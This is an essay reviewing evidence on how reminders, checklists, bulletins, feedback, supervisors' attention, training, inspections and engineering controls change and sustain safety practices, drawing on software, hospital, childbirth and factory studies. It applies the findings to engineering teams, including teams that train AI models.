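For *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of user registration code with two planted security faults. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

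The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of four groups. The first received no special guidance. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same information as the second, plus either a general 22-item checklist or a seven-item one written for the code they were reviewing.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
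|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, plus 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, plus seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction alone made a large difference. Across both faults and all three instructed groups, reviewers found 54% of the faults they could have found, about four and a half times the 12% found without instructions. Braz and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they say the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Eight is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an event is common.

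Earlier experiments on writing code had similar results. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and others of 40 computer science students, half of whom were told to store passwords securely. Of those 20, 12 took at least some measures to do so, and none of the other students did. Many developers evidently know how to avoid security faults but don't apply that knowledge until somebody mentions security.

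The checklists produced no significant improvement, even in conditions that should have favoured them. The researchers wrote the seven-item list knowing which faults they had planted, whereas a company would have to write its list before finding the faults. The software also warned reviewers about any items they had left unanswered.

The checklists may still have had an effect. The researchers' estimates imply that the short list could have done anything from cutting the odds of spotting the weak algorithm by more than half to quadrupling them. Of the 76 people who had a list, 32 said it helped, for example by sending them back to a line they had skimmed. But several others said they had already found the fault, and some read the list only after finishing their review.

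Some of the failures show the limits of reminders. One reviewer with a checklist saw the MD5 algorithm and thought it was a good choice. A checklist can remind an engineer to check the algorithm, but if she doesn't know which algorithms are weak, she needs training or an automatic code check that rejects them.

So a checklist may help code reviewers most by telling them what kind of problem to look for, and one sentence can do that almost as well as 22 questions. For example, a team that trains AI models could ask whoever reviews a change to the reward code to look specifically for anything that might reverse or distort the reward. This takes almost no time and might catch faults like the flipped sign at OpenAI.

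The experiment doesn't show whether the one-sentence instruction would still work after six months, because each person reviewed only one piece of code, once, when the instruction was new to them. An engineer who sees the same sentence above every change will probably stop reading it. The researchers also counted only the two planted faults, so the results don't show whether reviewers who concentrated on security missed more ordinary bugs.

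The instruction seems to have worked because it directed code reviewers' attention to security. Reviewers who did not receive it had no particular reason to think about security, and several said afterwards that they had been concentrating on other qualities of the code. The code of ethics seems not to have worked because everybody in that experiment already knew what to think about.

### Google's volunteers and their toilet bulletins

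Around 2006, Google was growing fast and had many costly bugs and releases it had to withdraw. According to CMCrossroads' *Testing on the Toilet*, its developers outnumbered its specialist testers by ten to one, so developers had to test more of their own code. A group of engineers who called themselves the Testing Grouplet tried in their spare time to persuade developers to do this.

The Grouplet's members chose the subject themselves and tried whatever they could think of. Weekly beer parties were fun but reached too few people. Classes for new engineers, talks by well-known experts and annual "Fixit" days worked better and became regular events.

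The volunteers' most famous idea was to put flyers in the toilets, where people have time to read. Someone suggested it as a joke, according to Google's testing blog. Each flyer was a single page on one testing technique or tool. By January 2007 the volunteers were posting them in almost 500 stalls around the world, as Levesque (2007) reported in *We Want You to Write More Tests. Yes, You*.

The Grouplet's other well-known project was Test Certified, a series of levels that a team could reach by improving its tests. According to a summary on BestHub, a site for developers, level five required tests to exercise at least 60% of a team's code and engineers to add a test whenever they fixed a nontrivial bug. The summary also says that most projects stopped at level three and that some slipped back after reaching their level. Google eventually replaced the scheme with an automatic daily measurement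 of each project's health, partly because teams had by then adopted the testing habits.

This account of success is plausible, but it comes mostly from participants or from people repeating what participants wrote. Google was also hiring quickly and changing its tools throughout those years, and with no comparison group, the Grouplet's effect is hard to separate from those changes. A certificate that a team earns once is also weak evidence of what the team does a year later.

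### What the usage logs show about the bulletins

There is better evidence on whether bulletins lead developers to use new tools. *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?* (2019), by Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied 12 tools that had featured in a bulletin. It used Google's automatic records of how many developers ran each tool each day.

For each tool, the researchers predicted how many people would have used it without the bulletin. To help remove the background trend, they took account of the tool's use over the previous six months and of trends in more than 10,000 other tools. They then compared the prediction with actual use in the three weeks after the bulletin went up. Usage was significantly higher than predicted for 11 of the 12 tools.

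| Tool | Extra daily users | Change from prediction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds programs automatically | 264 | +378% | Gain lasted |
| Formats code in several languages | 138 | +189% | Gain lasted |
| Tidies code in the Python language | 63 | +1,710% | Gain lasted |
| Writes documentation | 28 | +5,233% | Fell back |
| Searches past code changes | 14 | +152% | Fell back |
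| Finds differences between builds | 12 | +1,000% | Fell back |
| Sets up test environments | −2.4 | −15% (could be chance) | No gain to lose |

The percentages can mislead, because a tool that almost nobody used can grow fiftyfold and still have fewer than 30 users a day. The last column is more informative. Developers could use the three tools with lasting gains every day, while the three that fell back were for occasional problems. Someone who tries a daily tool has a reason to use it again the next day, so she may form a habit before she forgets the bulletin.

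But the researchers judged these later patterns by looking at graphs. They chose three weeks for the main analysis because they expected the bulletins' own effect to be brief, and thought that whether people kept using a tool would depend on the tool and on their work.

The selection of tools also made the bulletins look more effective. Of the 27 bulletins that introduced a suitable tool, the researchers dropped six because the tool never reached ten daily users before or after its bulletin. This made statistical sense, but it was especially likely to exclude bulletins that persuaded nobody. If all six had failed, the bulletins would have worked for 11 of 18 tools instead of 11 of 12.

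The logs also show why recollections need checking. The creator of a tool for comparing web pages thought his bulletin had made a big impact because many people had asked questions about the tool. He was surprised when the logs showed 1.2 extra users a day.

Volunteers posted the bulletins unevenly, and only 47% of the developers who answered a survey at headquarters said they usually saw one in their toilets. Drawing lots for which buildings got each bulletin would have allowed an even better test, close to a cluster randomised trial, at almost no cost. Any company with several offices could still do this.

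Bulletins may be much worse at changing behaviour that people already know about. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention an experiment by Mackert and others, in which observers hid in toilet stalls for 30 hours to see whether posters made people wash their hands. The posters had no significant effect across 1,005 people. Everybody knows about handwashing, whereas a Google developer may never have heard of a tool that saves her an hour a week. She also benefits from the tool immediately, while most safety precautions have no immediate benefit.

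The evidence is indirect even for the Grouplet's own purpose. The logs record which tools people ran, so they can't show whether developers wrote more tests or whether Google had to withdraw fewer releases.

### Seeing what colleagues use

Google's developers also learned about tools from each other. Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people who had started using the automatic build tool at least six months after its bulletin, and several had heard about it from a coworker.

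Tools seem to spread more when colleagues can see them in use. After initial interest faded, the tool for searching past code changes gained users gradually over several years. Developers often built it into scripts that they shared with the whole company, so other people came across it while reading code. A tool for adjusting a simulated phone ran only on each developer's own machine, and its use stayed fairly flat. This comparison covers only two tools, which also differ in other ways.

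In a survey by Witschey and colleagues, the strongest predictor of whether a developer would use a security tool, among the factors measured, was whether she could observe her peers using one. The survey can't show that observing peers causes adoption, because a company that takes security seriously will both give developers more colleagues who use security tools and put more pressure on them to use the tools themselves.

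In *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools*, Murphy-Hill and Murphy (2010) interviewed 18 programmers about how they came across new tools. Learning from a colleague worked well but did not happen often. Regular meetings and working side by side can make it happen more, as can code review, which already requires one engineer to look at another's work. Slides by two Google employees, Trenk and Tewary, show reviewers linking to old toilet bulletins in their comments, so colleagues get the advice when they need it.

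In interviews with twelve security experts, Weir and colleagues similarly found that many of the most effective ways to find security problems involved one person questioning another, as in code review and pair programming. As Braz and colleagues summarise it, this is expert opinion, not the result of a measured comparison.

### Experiments and testimony

Only the studies of the code of ethics and of code review randomly assigned professional developers to different conditions. They provide the best evidence here about cause and effect, but each participant took part in a single sitting, so the studies didn't measure lasting change. The Karlsruhe experiment measured real programming, but without random assignment and only shortly after the course. Google's records cover developers' behaviour over a longer period and don't rely on memory, but they lack a randomised comparison.

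The claims that matter most to employers rest largely on testimony. Google's engineers believe that volunteers made testing normal at the company, and PSP teachers believe that most graduates drop the method without support. Both beliefs are credible, and some direct evidence supports the second. An employer who wants engineers to keep a new habit for years has to rely on this weaker evidence or run a trial.

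## Why do some changes outlast the programme that produced them?

The engineers who took the Personal Software Process course mostly stopped keeping logs once there was no assistant to send back incomplete paperwork. They may not have fully mastered the method, in which case more teaching might have helped. Or the assistant's checking may have kept the habit going, and they needed someone to continue it. One way to tell is to start a programme, stop it on purpose and watch what people do.

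### Withdrawing the feedback

Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978), in *A behavioral approach to occupational safety*, tested a safety programme in two departments of a food manufacturing plant. They listed the safe ways of doing each job and observed the workers over 25 weeks. Partway through, they explained and displayed the safe methods and began giving frequent feedback on how well workers followed them. They introduced the programme at different times in the two departments so that they could better distinguish its effects from those of anything affecting the whole plant at once. They later withdrew the programme.

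| Department | Safe performance before | During the programme | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 96% | 71% |
| Second | 78% | 99% | 72% |

The feedback had most likely been sustaining the workers' safe behaviour, and Komaki and colleagues concluded much the same. The workers had liked the programme, and they can hardly have forgotten within a few weeks how to do jobs they had just been doing safely almost every time.

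The programme was short and ran in only one plant, and a longer period of feedback might have formed more lasting habits. The company later kept the programme going, and its injury rate continued to fall. That is encouraging, but without a comparison plant, the fall could be part of a background trend.

### Michigan's intensive care units

The best-known safety improvement that did last concerns infections in intensive care. Doctors there often put a central venous catheter, a narrow tube for drugs and fluids, into one of a patient's large veins. The tube can also let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to get clinicians to do five things:

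1. Wash their hands.
2. Use full barrier precautions, such as a sterile gown and drapes, when inserting the catheter.
3. Clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
4. Avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, where possible.
5. Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

American health authorities already recommended all five practices, and the programme added a system for carrying them out. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, supported by coaching, a conference call every two weeks and a statewide meeting twice a year. Units kept the supplies in one cart and used a checklist. If a clinician skipped a step, staff stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. Staff also discussed every day whether to take catheters out. Teams saw their number of infections each month and their infection rate each quarter.

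The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 43 kept it in their catheter carts.

The first paper followed the units for 18 months. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) extended the follow-up to 36 months. The rates below are infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.

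| Time since the programme was in place | Median rate | Mean rate | Adjusted rate compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 3 months | 0 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 16 to 18 months | 0 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 34 to 36 months | 0 | 1.1 | 0.34 |

The adjusted fall of 66% is a better guide to the improvement than the 86% fall in the mean infection rate, because a few units with very high rates pulled up the baseline mean. A small unit can reach such a rate by chance, since one infection in 50 catheter-days is a rate of 20 per 1,000 catheter-days. Only 55 of the 103 units supplied baseline figures, mostly because the others had started the programme straight away, but the 43 units with continuous records showed a similar pattern.

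After the first 18 months, the infection rate neither rose nor clearly fell further for another year and a half. Most of the studies of short courses had much shorter follow-up. A later analysis, *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Watson and Goeschel, 2016), found that infections kept declining from 2005 to 2013.

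The change can't really be said to have outlasted the programme, though, because parts of the programme continued after the initial research funding ended. The organisers told units to keep a team in place, teach the practices to new staff, collect infection data every month and report the rates. There was no money to check formally whether units did this, but nearly all said informally that they had. Units also kept meeting to work on other safety projects. An insurer paid hospitals for submitting their infection data in the first year, and for keeping infections low after that.

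The Michigan study therefore has no equivalent of the food plant's withdrawal phase. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the improvement would have lasted if units had stopped seeing their infection rates. Thirteen units left after the first 18 months because they didn't want to pay a fee to the state hospital association. Their later infection rates would have been very informative, but the analysis doesn't include them.

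### Was it the checklist?

Popular accounts gave much of the credit to the checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, call the idea that a simple checklist did it a myth. They give six reasons for the programme's success, most of them social:

- Units felt pressure to join, and then to conform, because others like them were doing so.
- Regular contact between units created a community whose members expected things of one another.
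- Staff came to see infections as a social problem, and the campaign against them as a movement within their own profession.
- Several different measures together built a commitment to doing better.
- Data on infection rates acted as a discipline.
- The organisers made skilful use of "hard edges", meaning that they could be firm when they needed to be.

If this explanation is right, a hospital that copies only the checklist will not get the results it hoped for. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues devised the explanation after the event. Two of the five had helped to lead the programme. The other three, all social scientists, built the theory from the leaders' recollections, the original plan and general social science. No one had done fieldwork in the units while the programme ran. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method is no substitute for watching a programme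 as it happens.

They also considered whether hospitals might have made their own infection figures look better than they were. They cite a separate study in which deaths fell in participating units compared with units outside the programme. This is some evidence that patients benefited, although it doesn't show which part of the programme helped them.

### The English copy

Hospitals in England then tried to repeat the result through a two-year programme, described by Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012) in *'Matching Michigan'*, that introduced similar measures to intensive care units in stages. More than 200 units took part. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, infections in adult units fell by 60%, though units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported them.

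The fall in infections in England was close to Michigan's adjusted fall of 66%. But the English programme had a comparison group, where infections fell at a similar rate, so the programme may have added little to an improvement that was already under way.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), researchers interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units, 17 of which had joined the programme. The researchers judged that the programme had a low impact in 11 of the 17, which did little for it beyond collecting the data. They also saw the recommended practices in use at the two units that had not joined.

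Supporters of the social explanation can reasonably argue that England copied the programme's outward form without its community. But if the practices had already spread, even a perfect copy would have had little left to improve. Michigan had no comparison group for infections, so part of its 66% fall may also have been improvement that was happening anyway, and nobody can now tell how much. The Michigan researchers had wanted to assign units at random, but every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date.

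### Coaching birth attendants in India

A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh is a better test of what happens when support ends. The BetterBirth programme introduced a WHO checklist for childbirth, related to the surgical one, with 28 practices arranged at four points between admission and discharge. *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist* describes how the programme began with local officials and the heads of each facility, followed by a two-day launch for staff. Coaches then visited regularly for eight months to watch births and give feedback. They were nurses from the same area with training in childbirth care, so they were almost peers, but they came from outside the facility and had a set programme to promote.

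*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* reports the main results of a trial in which researchers paired 120 similar facilities and randomly gave the programme to one in each pair. In 15 of the pairs, observers recorded how many of 18 practices the birth attendants carried out.

| Time since the programme began | Coached facilities | Comparison facilities | Gap |
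|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, with coaching under way | 73% | 42% | 31 points |
| 12 months, four months after coaching ended | 62% | 44% | 18 points |

The birth attendants kept more than half of the gain. This is one of the few randomised results to show a change in behaviour fading only in part; the workers in the food plant went straight back to where they had started. With only two measurements, it is impossible to tell whether the birth attendants had settled at 62% or were still on the way down.

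The programme changed behaviour for at least a year but had no detectable benefit for mothers and babies. A mother or baby died, or the mother had a serious complication, within seven days of 15.1% of births in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others. The trial covered about 157,000 births, and its confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in risk to an 18% increase.

In *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found that more frequent coaching was associated with better adherence but, again, not with better health, so too little coaching may not explain the lack of health improvement.

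A second analysis, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, covers 3,274 observed births and found that each additional practice staff carried out was associated with 18% lower odds of the baby dying. At 12 months the gap of 18 points amounted to about three extra practices per birth. If each one really cut the odds by 18%, three would have cut them by about 45% (0.82³ = 0.55), yet the trial found no reduction in babies' deaths.

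The association probably reflects something else, such as better-run facilities doing more of the practices and also saving more babies in other ways. Coached staff may also have done better when an observer was in the room than at the great majority of births, which were unobserved. Either way, an engineering manager should be fairly sure that a practice prevents failures before she spends years maintaining it.

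### Changing what supervisors talk about

Changes can outlast a programme when supervisors reinforce them, because a supervisor is normally still there a year after the coach has left. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, has based several experiments on this idea. Precautions seldom bring an immediate reward, and he argues that a supervisor can supply one just by noticing them.

In the first experiment, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), workers described their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week the supervisors learned how often they had talked about safety. Their own managers saw the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a high priority.

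Zohar and Luria (2003) report in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that the share of conversations dealing with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell in the 18 work groups whose supervisors received feedback, while nothing changed in 18 comparison groups. Earplug use also improved. The changes lasted after the weekly feedback ended, but the managers had learned to interview workers themselves and give occasional feedback, so here too part of the programme continued.

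Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery, a pasta and baked goods plant, and a dairy. After two months of baseline measurements, supervisors received feedback for three months. Their managers compared them with one another and set goals, and senior managers saw regular summaries that included production figures. Researchers kept measuring for four months afterwards.

| Workplace | Safety-related conversations before | At the end of the feedback | Four months later | Unsafe behaviour eventually fell to |
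|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, processing | 35% | 50% | 70% | Near zero |
| Refinery, canning | 25% | 40% | 65% | Near zero |
| Baked goods | 54% | 68% | 68% | Near zero |
| Dairy | 15% | Still rising | Nearly 50% | About 30% |

Supervisors in two of the companies talked about safety more after the feedback stopped than while they were receiving it, the opposite of what happened in the food plant in 1978. Zohar and Luria's explanation is that managers, who were told from the start that they would be responsible for keeping up the change, had redefined the supervisor's job.

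The behaviour that changed least was propping doors open at the dairy, which workers still did about 40% of the time. Closing a door meant stopping a cart or forklift twice on every trip. A supervisor's approval seems able to outweigh a small inconvenience more easily than one that recurs all day.

These results are strong enough to raise doubts, and the design is weaker than in the 2002 experiment. The three company studies report no comparison groups. The baked-goods company was already improving, and a multinational with a strong interest in safety had recently taken it over. Zohar and Luria stress the close correlations between supervisors' talk and workers' behaviour, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate. Researchers also kept visiting during the four months of follow-up, so the workers were still under observation.

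*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a later experiment that assigned supervisors at random. Each supervisor in the experimental group received only two feedback sessions, based on reports from seven to nine of his workers. In slides on the study, Zohar (2014) concludes that this improved the safety climate, meaning workers' shared sense of how much safety matters to their superiors. But he labels the result on a questionnaire about safety behaviour "Contrary to expectations" and attributes it to the project's methods. He may be right, but the claim that supervisors' talk changes behaviour still rests mainly on the older work.

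### An illustration of decay and turnover

A practice can disappear from a team because people stop doing it or because the people who did it leave. A simple formula illustrates how the two combine, though its numbers are invented and real teams will not follow it exactly.

share following the practice after *t* years = *b* + *g* × (1 − *f*)^*t* × (1 − *q*)^*t*

*b* is the share before the course and *g* is the initial gain. Each year, forgetting removes a fraction *f* of the remaining gain and staff turnover removes a fraction *q*, because newcomers start at the old level.

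Suppose a team's engineers read sample outputs before 40% of their overnight training runs (*b*), and a course raises this to 70%, a gain of 30 points (*g*). If each year forgetting removes 30% of the gain and 20% of the staff leave, the team keeps 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of its gain after one year. That is 16.8 points, so the engineers then read sample outputs before about 57% of runs.

The second row of the table gives the level just before each new session of a yearly course, assuming that each session brings everyone, including newcomers, back to 70%.

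| Programme | At first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One course | 70% | 57% | 49% | 45% |
| Yearly course, just before the next session | 70% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| One course, with newcomers trained to the team's current level | 70% | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| One course, with feedback that prevents forgetting | 70% | 64% | 59% | 55% |

A single course loses five-sixths of its benefit within three years. Over those years, the share averages about 54% with one course and 63% with a yearly one, so the two extra courses add nine points. Feedback alone can't maintain the level because it doesn't help people who never learned the practice, and training newcomers alone can't because veterans forget. In this model, a team that does both stays at 70% without repeating the course.

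The BetterBirth figures suggest that the invented rates in the example may be optimistic. BetterBirth's gain shrank from 31 points to 18 in ten months. If it shrank at a steady rate, about 52% of the gain would be left after a year, close to the 56% in the example. But coaching continued for the first six months. If the whole loss came in the four months after coaching stopped, a team losing its gain at that rate would keep only about 20% of it after a year. With a yearly course, engineers in the example would then be reading samples before only 46% of runs by the next session.

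The formula also doesn't fit the food plant, where nearly all of the gain disappeared as soon as the feedback stopped. People who follow a practice only while someone is measuring it don't gradually forget it, so a refresher course probably wouldn't help them.

### What has to continue

Continued feedback is the best-supported explanation, because the food plant experiment removed it and safe behaviour fell sharply. Adherence in India also fell after coaching ended, which supports the same explanation. But collecting data is not enough, as the low-impact English units showed. Teams in Michigan told the researchers that it helped to have figures they believed and senior leaders who looked at them and found the resources to act on them. An engineering team could get most of this by automatically counting, each month, how many overnight runs began without anybody opening the samples, provided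 that somebody with a budget reads the count.

The evidence that supervisors' attention helps changes last is fairly good, mainly because Zohar's first experiment had comparison groups. It is less certain how long the effect lasts if the supervisors' own managers lose interest, because those managers took part in that experiment and at all three companies.

There is much less evidence that local ownership makes changes last than its popularity among writers on improvement would suggest. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* notes that Michigan's teams could choose the order of the measures and adapt details such as the layout of forms. This freedom was modest, because the five practices were fixed. The units had also volunteered, so their enthusiasm may have come before any sense of ownership. No experiment described here gave some teams a say and withheld it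 from others.

No one has tested induction by itself. Michigan's organisers asked for it and infections stayed low, but they also asked for several other things at the same time. The case for induction rests mostly on staff turnover. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, more than two-thirds of the people who took the original course will have gone after about five years. Induction is also cheap, and an engineer who learns in her first week that the team always reads the samples has no older habit to give up.

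Pronovost and colleagues also suspect, though they admit they have no data, that teams good at launching an improvement may not be good at keeping it going. If so, a manager might do well to hand a new practice, once it works, to someone who likes routine.

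## How do the three methods compare with enforcement and with changing the equipment?

A safety practice that depends on feedback, induction and a manager's attention takes effort every month for as long as the hazard exists. Two alternatives rely less on good habits. Someone with authority can inspect the work and penalise people who skip a precaution, or the employer can change the tools so that mistakes are difficult to make.

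Researchers have mostly compared one method with ordinary practice, so ranking the methods requires comparing results from different trials. The ideal experiment would randomly assign similar teams to a course, a checklist, a peer group, inspections or new tools, and follow them for years.

Comparing percentage-point gains from separate trials can be badly misleading, even if every trial is sound. If a method always gets people to follow a practice in a third of the cases where they had been skipping it, it adds 20 percentage points in a team that starts at 40% and three in a team that starts at 91%. The gain in one trial would be nearly seven times the gain in the other, and a reader who thought the trials tested different methods would wrongly conclude that one method worked better.

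### A common scale from medicine

Medicine comes closest to having a common scale for comparing such methods. Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, has collected trials of several ways to change what doctors and nurses do. Its reviewers report many of the results as the percentage-point increase in how often professionals followed a recommended practice, compared with colleagues who did not get the programme.

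| Method | Median gain in percentage points | Middle half of results | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational meetings | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | Moderate |
| Audit and feedback | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | Moderate |
| Paper reminders printed by a computer | 6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 | Moderate |
| Paper reminders prepared by hand | 8.5 | 2.5 to 20.6 | Moderate |

The figures for meetings, which include courses, seminars and workshops, come from *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021). Those for audit and feedback come from *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026). Reminders are the closest of the four to a checklist. A typical reminder is a note in a patient's file that a vaccination is due.

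Cochrane has also reviewed educational outreach, in which a trained outsider visits professionals at work, gives them information and sometimes comments on their performance. The latest edition of that review, *Educational outreach visits* (2007), is much older than the other reviews. A summary of this research, *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2008), describes the effects on prescribing as small and fairly consistent, though potentially important. The table has no separate row for peer study groups, although many of them use feedback.

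All these gains are modest. If a team reads sample outputs before 40% of its overnight training runs, a gain of four points would raise that to 44%. The averages (6.8 points for meetings and 6.2 for feedback) are higher than the medians, but the median is a better guess at what an ordinary programme will achieve. The spread of results matters even more to a manager, because at least a quarter of the feedback results showed no improvement or a decline.

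Reminders seem to do best, but half of the trials of computer-printed reminders concerned preventive care such as vaccination and cancer screening, where one prompt can lead to one simple act. The feedback trials dealt mostly with prescribing and test-ordering. In six trials that directly compared educational meetings with other methods, such as text messages, fees and office systems, the meetings did better by about ten points on average, though Forsetlund and colleagues rate this evidence as low in certainty. Six trials are not enough to show that courses work better than reminders, but they are a good reason not to use the table to rank the methods.

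The estimates have also shrunk over time. For audit and feedback, *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* lists a median gain of 7 points in Cochrane's 2003 edition. The median was 4.3 in the 140-trial edition summarised in *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*, and it is now 2.7. For educational meetings, the median fell from 6 points in 2009 to 4 in 2021. Some of the fall for feedback may come from a change in counting, since Ivers and colleagues went back and extracted every practice that each trial had targeted. The early trials may also have dealt with easier problems, or successes may have been more likely to be published.

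These gains look tiny beside those in the safety training trials, where the median effect on behaviour was 1.09 standard deviations. A standard conversion puts the two on one scale:

*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

Ivers and colleagues found an average odds ratio of 1.47 for feedback, which converts to a *d* of about 0.21 (0.385 × 0.551), a fifth of the safety training figure. The conversion is approximate, and doctors' prescribing may be harder to change than the way office workers adjust their chairs. But Ivers and colleagues accepted only objective measures of practice, whereas half of the six safety trials used questionnaires, so an engineering manager would be wise to expect an effect nearer the lower figure.

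Follow-up was also short in the trials of meetings that Cochrane's reviewers had collected by 2006, with a median of six months and a range of 14 days to two years. Forsetlund and colleagues found larger effects in the trials with shorter follow-up, which is consistent with the benefits fading.

### What the better programmes had in common

Both reviews also looked for features associated with larger effects. For meetings, these included goal-setting, feedback, comparison with other people and social support, all of which a peer group can provide. In the same analysis, lectures did slightly better than interactive teaching, the opposite of what Burke's team found for safety courses. Only a few trials had compared the two directly, and Forsetlund and colleagues rate that evidence as very uncertain.

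Feedback worked better when it covered a person's own practice instead of the team's, and when it compared that person with top performers. Comparing people with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. Feedback also worked better when it involved a respected local colleague the person already knew, and when it included specific advice on what to do next. Having people help write the action plan had no clear effect, which is weak evidence against the view that people must feel a change is their own before they will make it.

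Trials that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than those that gave it once, yet the food plant workers lost almost all of their improvement when the feedback stopped. The first result compares different trials, and researchers may choose repeated feedback for problems they already know are hard to fix, which would make it look less effective than it is. The food plant study followed the same workers before and after the feedback ended, so it is better evidence about what happens when feedback stops.

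### A hundred studies of accidents

Getting doctors to follow guidelines is different from preventing accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell Collaboration review by Dyreborg and colleagues (2022), is the broadest comparison of methods for preventing accidents. It covers 100 studies of 120 safety programmes. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared changes in groups with and without a programme, and 54 tracked records over time. For some measures, such as new laws, the only evidence comes from studies that tracked records over time.

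| Approach | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls, such as machine guards | More effective than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them |
| Several measures combined across an organisation | Moderate to strong effects, particularly if they include engineering controls |
| Intensive group discussion or counselling | Strong effect at medium-term follow-up, but limited evidence |
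| Changing the safety climate, for example through how leaders talk about safety | Modest effects, measured over a short time |
| Legislation | Helps to prevent accidents, with smaller effects |
| Enforcement | Works more consistently than legislation, also with smaller effects |
| General coaching, feedback and safety training | Less effective, and training is ineffective without other measures |
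| Physical exercise, such as strength training | No effect on accidents |

The finding on group discussion is the most encouraging for peer groups, because "medium-term" here means at least a year. But the reviewers describe these programmes as counselling, which suggests someone was leading them.

Dyreborg and colleagues' verdict on training is mostly consistent with the "strong" evidence that courses improve behaviour. They were judging whether programmes prevent accidents, and the training trials had found almost no effect on accidents either.

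Part of the advantage of engineering controls may come from aiming at one hazard rather than from the equipment itself, but how much is unclear. Suppose a hospital has 100 staff injuries a year, ten of them from needles. A safer needle prevents eight of the ten. A general safety course reduces every kind of injury by 8%, so it also prevents eight. If researchers count only needle injuries for the needle and all injuries for the course, they will report reductions of 80% and 8%, though both prevented the same number of injuries.

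The reviewers noticed that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent all injuries at once, for example through general safety training, without dealing with particular hazards. Programmes did better when they were based on firm evidence about what was causing the injuries. A course on one well-understood hazard would therefore be a fairer comparison with a machine guard than most of the courses in the review. The guard would still have the advantage of working when people forget their training.

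About a third of the studies were of high quality, a quarter were of moderate quality, and the rest were poor. The programmes that counted individuals covered nearly 32 million people, but two national measures accounted for 99% of them. The findings on most approaches come from few studies, and the reviewers could not check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. They call the evidence on training, behavioural programmes and safety climate limited or insufficient, so the low ranking of those methods is uncertain. They stopped searching for studies in July 2015. The general conclusion that changing the workplace works better than urging individuals to be careful seems more certain than the exact order of the rows.

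### What inspections add

Enforcement gives employers a reason to follow safety laws, usually the risk that an inspector will visit and fine them. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong, and those workplaces usually improve even without an inspection.

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which avoids this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared the inspected workplaces with similar, eligible ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses.

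Inspections also reach employers who would never have volunteered for a safety programme. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that legislation and enforcement can prevent many accidents in total even if the effect at each workplace is small.

An engineering manager can adopt random checks with little effort. Suppose her team starts 100 overnight runs a month and she picks five at random to see whether anyone read the samples. Each run then has a 5% chance of being checked. For an engineer who starts four runs a month, or 48 a year, the chance of at least one check in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. These 60 checks a year would reach nearly everyone and give the manager an unbiased estimate of how often the team follows the practice.

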